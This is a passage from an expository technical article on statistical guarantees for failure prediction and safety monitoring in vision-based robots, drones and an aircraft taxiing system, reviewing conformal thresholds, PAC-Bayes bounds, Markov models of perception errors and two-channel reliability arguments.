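| 10% (independent frames) | 1 in 100,000 |
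| 50% | 1 in 160 |
| 90% | 1 in 15 |
| 100% (full persistence) | 1 in 10 |

At 30 frames a second, five frames last only 0.17 seconds. The image hardly changes in that time, so a value near the bottom of the table is more plausible than independence.

Engineers can avoid guessing by treating each run of failing frames as one event and counting that event as a miss unless an alarm comes before a deadline.

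Kaakai and Raffi propose monitors that check the current output, its recent history and its likely near future. They report results only for the check on current images, tested on photographs of car welds. It caught 90% to 100% of images with substantial blur or bad brightness, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were correct. These figures measure how well it recognised degraded images, not how well it predicted wrong classifications.

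### Alarm thresholds from a few recorded failures

Engineers can also set the alarm threshold to guarantee a limit on the miss rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this with conformal prediction, the method that earlier gave intervals for depth errors. They collect M situations that turned out to be unsafe and record each one's warning score. In the simplest case, the threshold is the lowest of these scores. The alarm then misses a new unsafe situation only if it scores below all the others, which has a chance of 1/(M + 1), or 5% with 19 recorded situations.

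Luo and colleagues' general rule can also place the threshold above some of the recorded scores. It guarantees a miss rate of at most ε + 1/(M + 1), where the engineers choose ε. Luo and colleagues find that about 30 unsafe examples are enough in practice for a 5% limit.

The guarantee requires each new situation to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the new situation and the recorded ones is equally likely. New situations can still be related to each other, so several misses may happen together. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet.

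The 5% is also an average over all the sets of failures a team might have recorded, but a team has only one set. With 19 failures and the lowest score as the threshold, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The chance that it exceeds 10% is 14%. A team that wants 95% confidence in a 5% limit needs 59 failures, as in the earlier table. Luo and colleagues estimate that such confidence requires a number of failures proportional to 1/ε², or about 600 for ε = 5%. They use a general inequality that doesn't account for the threshold being low enough to catch every recorded failure.

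They tested the method on driving data with 50 to 70 unsafe examples. The miss rate stayed within the limit, and the false alarm rate was well below 1% on one of the two datasets. But these datasets include labelled positions for the other cars, and the warnings were about traffic coming too close, not errors by a vision network. On simulated grasps, a 5% miss rate came with an 11% false alarm rate.

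A guaranteed miss rate can hold even when the score is useless. When Luo and colleagues replaced the grasping score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps. Too few recorded failures also cause false alarms. With 10 failures and a target miss rate of 1%, any method that relies only on the ranking of scores must raise false alarms at least 89% of the time.

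The researchers compared miss rates across 100 random divisions of the data to check whether misses cluster. They consider the variation small, but the standard deviation was 3.7 percentage points for a 6% target. They also used only one trajectory from each driving scene, so the test could not detect misses that cluster within a scene.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same 25 unsafe quadcopter flights to build its warning system and set the threshold, so the lowest limit it can guarantee on the missed-failure rate is 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest needs separate flights to set the threshold. With 10 set aside, its lowest limit is 1/11, or 9.1%. On 500 test flights, using both safe and unsafe examples caused fewer false alarms than using either kind alone.

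### Limits that apply to whole episodes

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, treat each episode as one observation, so the frames within it don't have to be independent. A prediction is wrong if no alarm comes before a failure or if an alarm comes during a successful episode. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training episodes, the expected share of wrong predictions is at most

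training error + √[(D + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)],

where N is the number of training episodes and D measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point. This type of result is called a PAC-Bayes bound. Unlike the conformal guarantee, it lets the team choose how likely the limit is to hold for its own training data. With N = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the square root adds at least 2.2 percentage points to the training error. With N = 100, it adds almost 20.

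The researchers tested the method on a drone that avoids obstacles and a robot arm that picks up mugs. For each drone setting, they used 10,000 simulated environments to choose the starting point and another 10,000 to calculate the limit.

| Task | Episodes that fail in simulation | Limit on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
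| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, medium-quality policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |

The arm's result is 13.3%, slightly above the limit, but 30 trials are far too few to contradict it.

A limit on all wrong predictions only weakly limits missed failures. With scattered obstacles, the limit is 12.8% of episodes and 25.3% of episodes fail, so the predictor could miss about half of the failures without exceeding the limit. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate limits for misses and false alarms, which depend mainly on how many examples of the rarer outcome the team has.

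The predictor missed none of the 11 failures in the 30 real drone trials. This result alone shows only that the miss rate is below 24%, with 95% confidence. The researchers also generated the drone's depth images from obstacle positions measured by a motion-capture system, so the trials did not test a real camera.

The drone takes about half a second to stop and receives 20 images a second, so an alarm has to come at least 10 images before the collision. The formal definition counts an alarm at any time before the failure as correct, so a limit on missed failures based on it accounts for stopping time only if engineers set the alarm deadline 10 images earlier. The limit also applies only to new environments from the same source as the training environments.

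### Models of the camera, controller and robot together

Requiring every error to stay within the tolerance can be too strict, since a controller may recover from a brief mistake. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead calculate how often perception errors lead to an unsafe state. They study an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction.

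The researchers divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three. On 11,108 labelled images, they counted how often the network reported each zone for each true zone. These counts form a confusion matrix, which provides the error probabilities for a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. They also added a run-time guard that rejects suspicious images and takes new ones. The guard is a failure predictor that uses rules a decision tree learned from the network's internal activations. The tolerance was 1 m for position and 5° for heading.

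The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. The average heading error was 7.9° for all images and 6.4° for those the guard accepted. Since 6.4° is still above the 5° tolerance, the guard must have accepted some failures.

The model's published probabilities give the chance that two mistakes in a row turn the aircraft past its heading limit. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. There is a 27% chance that the controller turns it right, usually because the network wrongly estimates that it is pointing left. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. At the next step, there is a 3.7% chance that the controller turns it right again, past the limit. The chance of exceeding the limit within two steps is therefore 1.0%. With the guard, the two chances are 24% and 1.8%, and the combined chance is 0.4%.

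This calculation assumes that the network's mistakes are independent from one step to the next. Suppose instead that a shadow on the taxiway makes the network report "left" in both the first and second images. The chance of exceeding the heading limit within two steps is then 8.8% without the guard and 8.5% with it. Almost all of the guard's benefit disappears, because most of it came from preventing the second mistake.

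The guard's repeated readings raise the same problem. The system can try 10 times before it aborts, and the model assumes the readings are independent, so the chance of 10 rejections in a row is about 1 in 30 million. If the same shadow causes each rejection, the chance could be close to 17.9%. The aircraft would then abort often, which is safe only if stopping on the taxiway is safe.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state two further assumptions, that the test images are independent samples and that conditions do not change after the test. They also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but only for four steps, because longer calculations exceeded a two-hour limit. They left errors that never appeared in the data out of these intervals. For example, the network never reported "right" in the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left. Even if the images are independent, the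 95% upper limit on the rate of this error is 0.14%, not zero.

A successor to this work, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), uses a separate confusion matrix for each environmental condition. This can capture some persistence in the errors, because the weather usually stays the same from one image to the next. Suppose a network misreads 2% of images in normal light and 82% in low sun, and 10% of journeys take place in low sun. The average error rate is 10%, so with a single matrix and independent errors, the chance of five misreadings in a row is 1 in 100,000. With separate matrices, it is about 1 in 27.

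A team can also use such a model to design the controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeepDECS, which uses checks on the network to estimate the uncertainty of its outputs. It then builds a Markov model from the results and searches for a controller that meets the safety requirements. Such a controller might continue normally when an output passes the checks and slow down when one fails.

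Calinescu and colleagues call the resulting controllers correct by construction, but this applies only to the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that DeepDECS does not calculate confidence intervals. This omission may matter more when software chooses the controller, because the search can favour one that looks safe only when the data, by chance, understate an error rate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises some other verification methods for giving no coverage guarantee for a limited number of samples. Conformal prediction can provide such a guarantee by giving the controller a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability.

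### A second channel that may be perfect

Testing alone cannot easily support very low accident rates. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than one dangerous situation in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 independent situations without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way to support such a claim with less testing. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may have none. Then

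P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

B never fails if it is perfect, and otherwise the bound uses the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which situation the robot meets, so the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, even though the channels' failures may be related.

For a mobile robot, channel A could be the vision network with its failure predictor, and channel B a laser that stops the robot whenever anything is within braking distance. If A fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000 and the engineers are 99% sure that B never fails, the chance that both fail in a dangerous situation is at most one in 100,000.

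A learned failure predictor cannot serve as channel B if it is known to miss failures, because the probability that it is imperfect is then 1. The laser has the same problem in a building with glass doors. A single door that it cannot detect makes it imperfect, and the bound is then no better than channel A's failure rate. The engineers would have to exclude such buildings from the argument or add a sensor that detects glass.

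Engineers also rarely know either probability exactly, and their doubts about the two may be related. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that the bound does not solve this problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the team misunderstood the robot's surroundings when it designed both channels:

| | Probability | A fails | B is not perfect | Bound on both failing |
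|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings understood | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Surroundings misunderstood | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying the average for A by the average for B gives about 1 in 84,000. Averaging the bounds in the last column gives about 1 in 10,000, which is more than eight times as high. Nearly all of that average comes from the case where the team misunderstood the surroundings.
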